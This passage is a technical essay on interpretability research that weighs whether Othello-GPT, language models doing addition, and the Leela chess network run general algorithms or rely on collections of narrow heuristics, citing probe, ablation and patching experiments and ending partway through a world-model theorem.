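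Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the model's top choices were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often as the board filled up. They suggest that late in the game the model may also have shortcuts that don't need the full board, such as a rule that combines "this square is empty" with "the squares around it are mine". Editing the model's record of the board in late positions still changed its predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, so any such shortcuts work alongside the record rather than replacing it.

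### Other models, other rules

Other networks trained on Othello also keep a record of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes can read the board even from a model with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%. It would have stayed below 0.2% if each move had kept the single-move error rate.

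Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal activity. They learned a linear map from one model's final layer to another's and measured how closely the mapped activity matched. For random games the similarity was 73% to 97%, depending on the pair and the method. They consider this stronger evidence than probes provide that the models keep a record of the board. That seems doubtful, because the models in this comparison had been trained on only 20,000 games each, and at that stage they chose illegal moves in 27% to 38% of random positions. Models that make so many mistakes can't all share an accurate record of the board. Their activity may be similar because they all encode which squares the players have used and how far the game has gone.

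Stronger support comes from models that had to learn more than one game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) invented variants of Othello and trained transformers of Othello-GPT's size on pairs of games. In one variant, a capture flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the same moves give the same board as in ordinary Othello until someone traps three or more discs in one line. In another, captured discs disappear and a player may move next to any disc of their own. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

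A model trained on two of these games largely shares one record of the board between them. Chawla and colleagues used the probe vectors for ordinary Othello to edit the model's record of the board in the middle of a variant game, and this worked nearly as well as using the variant's own vectors. With scrambled tokens, the two sets of vectors looked unrelated at first, but a single rotation brought their similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors after the same treatment.

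For the variant that spares the middle discs, they also found how the model selects which rules to apply. The MLP in layer 4 writes a signal, mostly about squares whose colour differs between the two games, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. They then pushed this small circuit towards the variant in positions that could belong to either game. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, ordinary Othello's share of the probability fell from 48% to 1%. Removing the circuit lowered the total probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An average over all moves would hide that failure, since it affects the few inputs where the two games differ.

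These experiments establish that the model represents the board internally and uses that representation. They don't show how the model works out the board from the moves, or how it gets from the board to the legal moves. Either step could consist of narrow rules.

### From moves to colours

The 2024 forum post that called Othello-GPT a bag of heuristics examined both steps. The easiest part of tracking the board is telling which squares are empty, since a square is occupied once its token has appeared in the move list (the four centre squares are always occupied). A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, traces how the model does this. The first MLP layer has one neuron for each square that fires only when a player has just moved there. Attention heads in the same layer bring in the earlier moves, with one head covering the previous move, another the move before that,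 and others still earlier ones. Nanda and colleagues found that after this first round of attention, before any MLP has acted, a linear probe can already distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

Colours are much harder, because a single move can change several discs and later moves can change them back. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one case. It starts from the sixth move of a game in which A4 has just become occupied. After layer 0 (the layers run from 0 to 7) the probe can't tell whose disc is on C4, and after layer 1 it reads, correctly, "theirs", which is the post's word for "yours". Much of that change comes from L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1. The rule that the note assigns to this neuron is:

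*If a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

The reasoning behind the rule is sound if the disc just played on A4 captured B4 and C4 below it. That disc belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, so B4 and C4 now do too. D4 is also the opponent's, because it either was already their disc at the end of the captured line or was captured with the other two. The rule doesn't need to check that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the centre squares, which are filled from the start of the game.

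But the move on A4 may have captured discs along the top row or a diagonal and none in the column. The note reports on 50 games. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 both belonged to the opponent after the move on A4, and the neuron fired correctly. In six, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, both squares were occupied, but at least one belonged to the player about to move. The neuron fired anyway and pushed the record in the wrong direction. It was therefore wrong in seven of the 44 games in which it fired, or 16%.

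L1N421 catches the exception where B4 is empty but misses the one where B4 does not belong to the opponent. A neuron in layer 0 fires if the token for B4 has not appeared before A4, and this suppresses L1N421. That check needs only the list of moves, which attention can deliver immediately. Checking that B4 belongs to the opponent would require its colour, which the model is still computing this early in the network.

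Later layers correct the mistake. The probe first read the disputed square correctly after layer 1 in one of the seven games, after layer 3 in four, and after layer 4 in two. Before that, it often read the square as the opponent's or gave no clear answer. The forum post reports the same fluctuation for the board in general, with labels strengthening and weakening through layers 0 to 4 and mostly settling around layer 5. One would expect this if the model combines many rules that are each right most of the time. The toy example of sums that are even or multiples of 3 also combined rules, but those were always true, whereas this one is sometimes false.

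L1N421 is a strong example, but it is only one neuron, and even in the case that led to its discovery it supplied only about 37% of the change in C4's label. Two similar neurons supplied another 30%. The note doesn't identify the components that override L1N421 in the seven bad games. The note's suggestion that the whole board comes from a great many rules like this is a conjecture, and the forum post says it can't rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

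### From colours to legal moves

The case for narrow rules is much stronger in the second step. Once the colours are known, a move is legal if at least one of a set of board patterns is present, and the post found neurons that detect these patterns. It treated each MLP neuron as a classifier that detects a pattern when the neuron's activity passes a threshold, and checked the detections against 60,000 real positions. It scored the neurons by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected. An F1 of 1 means no false detections and no missed cases.

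In the second half of the network, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Each responds to a small group of patterns that make the same square legal, so one neuron might fire when G1 is legal along its column or along a diagonal. The post counts 1,036 board patterns in Othello, and neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 with an F1 above 0.99 cover 75.2% of them. The true coverage may be slightly higher, because counting all lines gives 1,036 only if it includes the 76 that end on the four centre squares, where nobody can ever move. If none of the covered patterns is among those 76, the neurons cover about 81% of the remaining 960.

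Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its square by an average of 1.5% and raised the others by 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, which suggests that many neurons support each move. In layer 7, the last, switching off a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its square by an average of 15%. The post links this to the training data, which favor an even spread of probability over the legal moves. A plausible reason is that three sets of neurons boost a square that is legal along three lines, although it should be no more probable than a square that is legal along one. The last layer seems to remove the excess.

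The post also describes clock neurons, which respond to the move number regardless of which moves were played. Corners and edges are almost never legal early in the game but often are later, so the move number helps predict which moves are legal. These neurons fit the idea of a bag of heuristics very well, because no rule of Othello depends on the move number. It is unclear how much they affect the final prediction.

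### Rules from decision trees

The post tested for patterns chosen in advance. Singh and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the post's, wanted a method that would find a neuron's rule without such a list. For every MLP neuron, they trained a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. The questions could cover the state of any square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each tree had at most four questions in a row. The answers that lead to strong firing form a rule, such as "C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine", which makes C1 a legal move along a diagonal.

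A tree's R² is the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that the tree accounts for. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had trees with an R² above 0.7. Four questions are too few to cover the eight squares involved in a capture that runs the length of a row, so deeper trees might describe some of the remaining neurons. But a tree with an R² above 0.7 can still leave nearly 30% of the variation unexplained, so it can miss part of what its neuron does.

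Singh and colleagues tested the trees by replacing the neurons they described well, in several layers, with the predictions of four-question trees. The model still chose legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead replaced the same neurons with their average activity, accuracy dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. This suggests that the model depends on these neurons and that the trees approximate them well enough to replace them.

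Their other experiment is closer to the matter of predicting errors, because it removes the rules for a single pattern. For each of the 60 playable squares they chose two short patterns that make it legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They used the trees to find the neurons that respond to one of the two, and set those neurons to zero. Then they compared positions in which the square was legal because of that pattern with positions in which it was legal because of the other one, the control. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block:

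| Effect of the ablation | Targeted pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the square's logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Square loses over 90% of its probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Square loses over 99% of its probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |
| Legal-move accuracy afterwards (over 99.99% before) | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The neurons are clearly related to the patterns that the trees assign to them, but how specific they are depends on the measure. Near-total losses of probability were ten times as common for the targeted pattern, but the average loss was only twice as large. When the 12 squares next to the centre are included, the tenfold difference shrinks to fourfold. Singh and colleagues suspect that those squares share more of their neurons.

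Legal-move accuracy hardly changed, partly because of how the study defines it. If a position has eight legal moves, the model counts as accurate as long as its top eight squares are all legal. Illegal squares normally have logits far below the legal ones, so a legal square's logit can drop a lot and still rank above them. In one of the paper's examples, an ablation cut a legal square's logit from 8.56 to 4.05, making the square about 90 times less probable relative to any square whose logit did not change. The model still counted as accurate because the illegal squares' logits were about 2.2.

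Redundancy explains the rest. In about two-thirds of the targeted cases, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability even though the neurons that supposedly made it legal were off, so other parts of the model must have contributed to its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that their trees miss other mechanisms. These could be neurons with less tidy rules, neurons that respond to several patterns at once, or shortcuts like the ones Nanda and colleagues suspected in the endgame.

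Redundancy makes it harder to predict mistakes from a list of rules. In Othello-GPT, a missing or faulty neuron usually makes a legal move less probable without changing how the moves rank. If the model had only one neuron per pattern, the same fault would make it choose an illegal move or miss a legal one whenever that pattern came up. Predicting an actual mistake in Othello-GPT requires knowing that every mechanism supporting a legal move is weak in the same position, or that several rules wrongly support the same illegal square.

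### The part without a good explanation

The trees are given the true colours of the discs, so they mostly explain what happens after the model has worked out the board. The blog post *othello gpt 1* (March 2025) observed that the known circuits came from the end of the computation, where the model turns the board it has worked out into moves. Working out the board is harder, because which discs a move flips depends on the colours before the move, and those depend on earlier flips. A person would replay the game one move at a time, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers in which to account for up to 59 moves. Whether any tidier method would fit into those layers is a separate question.

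The model somehow computes which discs each move flips, and it uses this information to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can read which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 of up to 0.97. When they subtracted the "flipped" vector for one disc, the model's predictions moved most of the way towards those for a board on which that disc had kept its colour, and the average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

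A bachelor's thesis written up in 2025 looked for the rules behind these flips. It defined each rule by a direction, a number of discs and a final square. The rule holds if exactly that number of "mine" discs must flip along the line before it reaches a "yours" disc on the final square. If the model computed the board with a bag of rules like L1N421's, there might be neurons that each handle one or a few such cases. The thesis looked for them by comparing each neuron's average activity when a rule holds and when it doesn't. It took a large enough gap as a sign that the neuron is active when the rule is true and inactive otherwise. Singh and colleagues read the results differently. They describe the thesis's circuits as global ones that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, and they say their own method can't capture these circuits because they consider them explicitly not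 rule-based.

Even if that description is right, it doesn't refute the findings about L1N421, which does what the note describes in all 50 games. Singh and colleagues also found individual neurons that fire when a particular disc, such as the one on G2, has just flipped. Of the four neurons that best matched G2, two wrote "G2 is theirs" into the record and the other two did something else. Narrow rules therefore help the model work out the board, but they may be only part of a computation spread over many neurons and attention heads. If so, "bag of heuristics" describes well how Othello-GPT picks moves from a board, but it hasn't been shown to describe how the model works out the board.

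To settle the question, someone would need a list of rules for layers 0 to 4 that reproduces the colours of all the discs, including the temporary mistakes along the way. Singh and colleagues also replaced neurons in those layers with trees, but only the neurons that the trees described well. They left the attention heads and all the other neurons in place.

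## Are the narrow rules a general algorithm in disguise?

A neuron that fires when a sum ends in 4 could be one of hundreds of unrelated rules, or part of a single method for adding numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into studies that report algorithms and studies that report heuristics. Some models appear in both groups. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the main rival account is based on those two models and a close relative of Llama 3 8B.

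The answer affects which errors to expect. A model with separate rules could lack one of them and fail only on the sums that need it. If all the rules use the same internal representation of the numbers, a fault in that representation should affect every kind of sum.

### Addition by rotation

The rival account began with small transformers trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 a team that included Neel Nanda, who also studied Othello-GPT, worked out what a one-layer network had learned. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the total. This is an exact, general method. Another team named it the "Clock" and found that some similarly trained networks use a different method, the "Pizza", so even in a tiny network, knowing the task isn't enough to know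 the algorithm.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. Then they measured how much each layer raised the logit of every possible answer. For "Put together 15 and 93", most MLP layers raised the logits of numbers close to 108. Some also raised those of evenly spaced numbers, such as all the even ones.

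These patterns are Fourier features, components of a model's activity that rise and fall at a regular interval, called the period, as the number increases. In GPT-2-XL, features with long periods gave the rough size of the answer, and features with short periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, gave its remainders when divided by those numbers. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five largest components was enough to identify 108. These features look very much like the range and remainder rules that Nikankin and colleagues saw in single neurons.

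The waves seem to come from training on ordinary text rather than training on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from scratch, it used only long waves and was less accurate. It reached perfect accuracy when they started training with the pretrained model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without further training, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. (Pythia gets 77% of these right, compared with 30% of Nikankin and colleagues' additions. The numbers are smaller, and the prompts include a short instruction that helps.) They propose that the models represent a number *a* as a point on a generalised helix:

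helix(*a*) = C × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The brackets hold nine entries. The first increases linearly with the number. The other eight are the coordinates of four points, each on its own circle. As the number increases, the points complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively. C is a fitted matrix, the same for every number, that maps the nine entries to a vector in the residual stream. With only one circle, the linear increase and the rotation would together trace an ordinary helix.

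On this account the model adds by rotating. Take 38 + 46 on a dial with ten marks, each 36° from the next. The number 38 points at 8, or 288°, and 46 points at 6, or 216°. Together they make 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. The other dials work in the same way:

| Marks on the dial | 38 points at | 46 points at | Their total points at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
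| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 38 | 46 | 84 |

The last dial already gives 84, but its marks are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could move the pointer to 83 or 86. The marks on the ten-mark dial are much farther apart, and it determines the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use the Clock because it protects against noise in this way. They also fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The line fit nearly perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of the sums with answers below 100. GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right.

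The model still has to turn the dials into logits. Suppose that each dial gives a candidate answer a vote equal to the cosine of the angle between the pointer and the candidate's mark, so that a perfect match gets 1 and the opposite side of the dial gets −1. If all four dials have equal weight, which is a simplification, the votes for 38 + 46 are:

| Candidate | 2 marks | 5 marks | 10 marks | 100 marks | Total |
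|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 184 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 86 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 85 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The dials read the same for 84 and 184, so the model needs the first entry in the formula, or a longer wave, to separate them. After that, the numbers most easily confused with 84 are 74 and 94. Consistent with this, more than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numbers are off by exactly 10. But a bag of remainder rules and broad range rules would tend to make the same mistake, so these errors aren't evidence for the Clock over the bag.

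### How much the Clock explains

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector for its first number with the helix's approximation of the vector for another number, and measured how much the logit of the new sum's answer rose. It rose by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 rise with the real vector. An approximation using the nine directions that capture the most variation in the vectors raised it by 6.13. The helix also did better than these directions when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. It failed, as expected, when they shuffled the numbers before fitting.

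In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads copies the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the prompts when all the others are held at their average activity. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, roughly 75% of the performance remained.

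What they couldn't find is the addition itself. Adding two angles requires multiplication:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 38 and 46 on the ten-mark dial, this is 0.31 × (−0.81) − (−0.95) × (−0.59) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the model uses an identity like this one but could not isolate the step.

The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum accounts for less of what happens at the last token. The paper suggests that the cause may be Llama's gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums, and that Llama probably uses a modified method. In principle, though, gated neurons should make the Clock easier, because one weighted sum could supply cos *x* and the other cos *y*.

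The helix describes other arithmetic less well. It did worse than the nine statistical directions for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0. It also has no component that repeats every 13 numbers, so it doesn't obviously explain the neuron in Llama 3 8B that fires when a product is a multiple of 13.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of units called features, and followed how the features influence each other. Features tend to fire on clearer patterns than neurons do.

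One path estimates the size of the answer. It includes a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates another feature for sums near 92. A separate path works out the last digit. One of its features activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The two paths are largely separable. When the researchers reversed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 is the correct last digit for 9 + 9, but that may be luck, since reversing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

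The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums, and the researchers concluded that the model uses several heuristics rather than one coherent program. But a rule that responds to a very narrow pattern can still be useful in many different contexts. This one fires in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes that starts at minute 6 should end at minute 45. It also fires in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where it helps to predict that the volume appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

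There is a mathematical reason to expect entries like this. Consider a unit that fires when one weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and suppose that it should fire whenever two numbers add up to 5. The weighted sums for (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the same total as those for (1, 3) and (2, 4), because the same numbers appear in the same places. If the unit fires for both of the first two pairs, it must fire for at least one of the others, and those add up to 4 and 6. Such a unit can't recognise a sum directly from separate codes for the two numbers. Some other step has to come first, so finding narrow intermediate rules is no evidence against a general method. (Llama's gated neurons escape this limit.)

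### Can both accounts be right?

Anthropic's researchers see their two paths as roughly the coarse and fine versions of the Clock's dials. This can also reconcile the Clock with the heuristic neurons, because a neuron that responds to one dial behaves like a narrow rule.

Suppose a neuron computes the cosine vote for 84 on the ten-mark dial and fires when the vote exceeds 0.9. It fires for every sum that ends in 4. If it instead used the 100-mark dial and a threshold of 0.8, it would fire for sums from 74 to 94, so a researcher would label it a range neuron. It would also fire for sums from 174 to 194 unless something suppressed it, but a researcher who tested only sums below 100 would not notice.

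Feucht and colleagues found neurons that fit this description in Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, take part in both plain addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours. They cluster by period, and each neuron writes to the dial whose period matches its own firing pattern. The periods suit base 10, such as 2, 5 and 10, even for months, where a period of 12 would seem more natural. A plot of one of these neurons' activity could easily suggest a remainder rule.

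In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from a question about the month six months after August into a plain addition. The model favoured 14, as expected, but the probability of 114 also rose. The dials predict this kind of confusion, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all four, just as 84 and 184 do. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds when it works with months because months never require them.

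*Modular Arithmetic* offers a third description, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds. Its main test replaces one group's activity during a sum with that group's activity from another sum. For example, putting the units activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, this produced the intended answer for 51% of additions when it targeted the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The units group could be the neurons that respond to the ten-mark dial. But the three groups together include about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, so the description is hardly compact. The main tests also avoided carries, where the digits are no longer independent.

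*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model counts characters to decide where to break lines. It argues that discrete features and smooth curves can sometimes be equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. That seems the best reading of the evidence on small sums, but it doesn't follow that one method covers all addition. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* reports that the small model Gemma 2 2B uses substantially different computations for closely related arithmetic tasks, which is hard to explain if the model uses a single general procedure.

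### An experiment to separate them

Waves in a model's number representations don't prove that it uses a Clock. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, older kinds of network and classical word embeddings. A linear classifier can read off a number's remainder from only some of these representations, and the paper proves that the waves are necessary for this but not sufficient. The measurement can also be fragile. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the wave with period 2 in GPT-J when they analysed 360 numbers, but not 361.

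Ablation doesn't settle the matter either, because ten separate digit detectors and one shared dial would break in the same way.

A better test is to change the model's representation of a number instead of removing part of it. If the model represents digits on a shared dial, where turning by one mark adds one to any number, then an edit that researchers learn from some sums should work on others. Learning to change a 4 into a 5 wouldn't help change an 8 into a 9 if the model used ten unrelated detectors.

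Feucht and colleagues came close to this test. They learned the directions of the dials from plain additions, then used them to change the internal sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The edits usually shifted the model's output towards the intended answer, which is good evidence for a shared geometry. But the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, and they suspect that changing these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Other neurons may carry information about the sum that isn't in the dials.

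A stricter test would turn every dial by half a step, to a position that represents no whole number. If the later layers use the dials, the model should split its preference between two neighbouring answers, such as 84 and 85. If they use unrelated detectors, we have no reason to expect that pair. Kantamneni and Tegmark have shown that GPT-J's representations are ordered in the way this test needs. They fitted a circle with period 100 while leaving out every number ending in 3, and the missing numbers landed roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95.

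### What eight layers allow

A commenter under the 2024 forum post argued that a transformer of Othello-GPT's size might not be able to do anything much tidier than combine narrow rules.

To replay a game, Othello-GPT would have to build the board after move 20 from the board after move 19. If it finishes its record of each board in layer 5, then at the token for move 20, attention in layer 5 or below can read only an unfinished board for move 19, because attention reads what earlier layers have produced. Layer 6 can read the finished board, but the board for move 20 should also be finished by then.

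So the information the model uses from earlier moves must be only partly worked out. This rules out a component that only calculates which discs flip, because it would need its own past results as input. The commenter suggests that in Othello-GPT, "partly worked out" means probably but not certainly right. Neuron L1N421, whose mistakes the later layers correct, fits that description.

The commenter also doubts that rules for the whole board would use fewer resources than rules for particular squares, because even a general check for a line of discs would have to run once for each place where the line might appear, all in the same pass.

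If this is right, the fallible rules found in Othello-GPT don't mean that training missed a better algorithm. But the argument is informal, and it doesn't rule out a clever parallel shortcut. Another commenter suggested looking for one by training a narrower network on a small but varied set of games, to see whether it would grok a simpler method.

### Long lists with short descriptions

Another reply to the post questioned whether a list of rules really differs from an algorithm. Its example was a standard circuit for adding numbers quickly, in which each part performs only a simple logical operation and none looks like an algorithm by itself.

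Carrying shows how this works. Someone who adds 457 and 548 by the school method carries from right to left, one column at a time. A parallel circuit can instead check for a carry into the thousands with separate rules, any one of which is enough:

- The hundreds add up to 10 or more.
- The hundreds add up to 9, and the tens to 10 or more.
- The hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, and the units to 10 or more.

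For 457 + 548 the last rule applies, and the answer is 1,005. Each rule is narrow, and 20-digit numbers would need 20 of them for the final carry alone. But they all follow from a single rule, which is that there is a final carry if some column adds up to 10 or more and every column to its left adds up to 9.

The reply's criterion comes from the theory of circuits. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a task at every size takes a family of circuits. If the circuits could be unrelated, the answers could simply be built into them. Theorists therefore often require that a single program can generate every circuit in the family. By analogy, if a short description generates all of a model's heuristics, the model may be running an algorithm in parallel form.

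The rules for legal moves in Othello have such a description, because one requirement, that a new disc must trap enemy discs, generates all of the roughly one thousand board patterns. This requirement less clearly describes Othello-GPT, because only about three-quarters of the patterns have a neuron that detects them almost perfectly. A complete description of the model also has to include any irregular rules it uses for the other patterns, and the neurons that respond to the move number.

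Neurons such as L1N421 are harder to judge. A general version of its rule might mark the next two squares in a line as the opponent's whenever they are occupied and a player has just moved at the end of the line. If the model had such a neuron for every square and direction, a short description would cover them all, and together they could count as a compact algorithm even though the rule is sometimes false.

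Beckmann and Queloz use a similar standard when they reserve the term "principled understanding" for a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit connecting them. But the length of a description depends on its level of detail. The helix formula takes a few lines, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits for individual neurons have 27 adjustable numbers each, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 neurons they studied. A table of every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 has only 10,000 entries. The comparison is a little unfair, since the fits describe each neuron's behaviour as well as the answers, but it suggests that a simple method can take a lot of space to describe when it is spread over thousands of neurons.

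### Look-ahead in a chess network

One chess network is a counterexample to the idea that game-playing networks learn only shallow rules. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that suggests moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally searches through possible continuations, but the paper studies the network without any search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that receives the complete position as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board as Othello-GPT does.

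Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, they replaced the activity at single squares with activity from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing it at the destination of the third move (h4 in this example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, excluding the first move's destination and the square where the position was altered.

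Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, although they don't claim that it does so in every position.

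It is less clear that Leela has one general procedure for looking ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of the fifth and seventh moves in the network, counting both players' moves, although the seventh was faint. The network also seemed to process alternative lines of play. But the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 was most important when the opponent recaptured on the first move's square and the third move went elsewhere, as in the knight example. Other types of puzzle relied on different heads or on no single head. This variation is compatible with the possibility, raised in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, that Leela has learned specialised patterns that each span several moves.

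Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer prefers the right move but the final output doesn't. Signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles, where a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves.

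The late layers seem to override the solution because they favour safe play. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in most cases the network replaces a forcing move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The search that supplies Leela's training targets would put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move, so the goal of training doesn't explain the failures. A researcher who knew about Leela's look-ahead but not its safety heuristic would wrongly expect it to solve these puzzles.

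### What each word commits a claimant to

To show that a model uses a bag of heuristics, researchers need more than neurons with recognisable patterns. They should be able to state when each rule applies, and to remove or change one rule without changing the rest. The claim also implies that no short description generates all the rules, which is hard to establish because someone may find one later. If the claim is right, errors should cluster where few rules apply, or where several rules have exceptions at once.

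To show that a model runs an algorithm, researchers need a short description of the algorithm that also works on inputs they didn't use to find it. The algorithm's parts should mean the same thing wherever they appear, so an edit that adds one to 84 should also add one to 37. As the Leela case shows, researchers also need evidence that the algorithm's result reaches the output. If the model does run the algorithm, its errors should come from a faulty step, noise in a shared representation, or another mechanism that overrides the result.

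By this measure, addition of small numbers in Llama 3.1 8B looks more like an algorithm than its individual neurons suggest, because the same few dials serve several tasks. The evidence is much thinner for multiplication and division. A short general rule describes how Othello-GPT chooses legal moves, but its known neurons follow that rule only in part. The model tracks colours at least partly by using rules that are sometimes false.

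## What must go wrong if a model lacks a world model?

If a language model relies on narrow rules, some of them false, instead of an accurate model of its task, a simple argument suggests that it must fail on some inputs, but doesn't establish which ones. A 2025 theorem supports a similar conclusion about agents that pursue goals, but applying it to language models requires further argument.

### The theorem

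Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does reasonably well at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. Their proof gives a procedure for reconstructing the environment from the agent's choices alone.

The exact version assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the full current state and chooses its actions deterministically. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, whose length is called its depth, and a goal can also offer several sequences as alternatives.

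The agent also has to be competent. For every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate. If *δ* is 0.2 and the best possible policy would achieve a goal 90% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. For any *n* above 1, the observer can then estimate each transition probability with an error of at most

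|estimate − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

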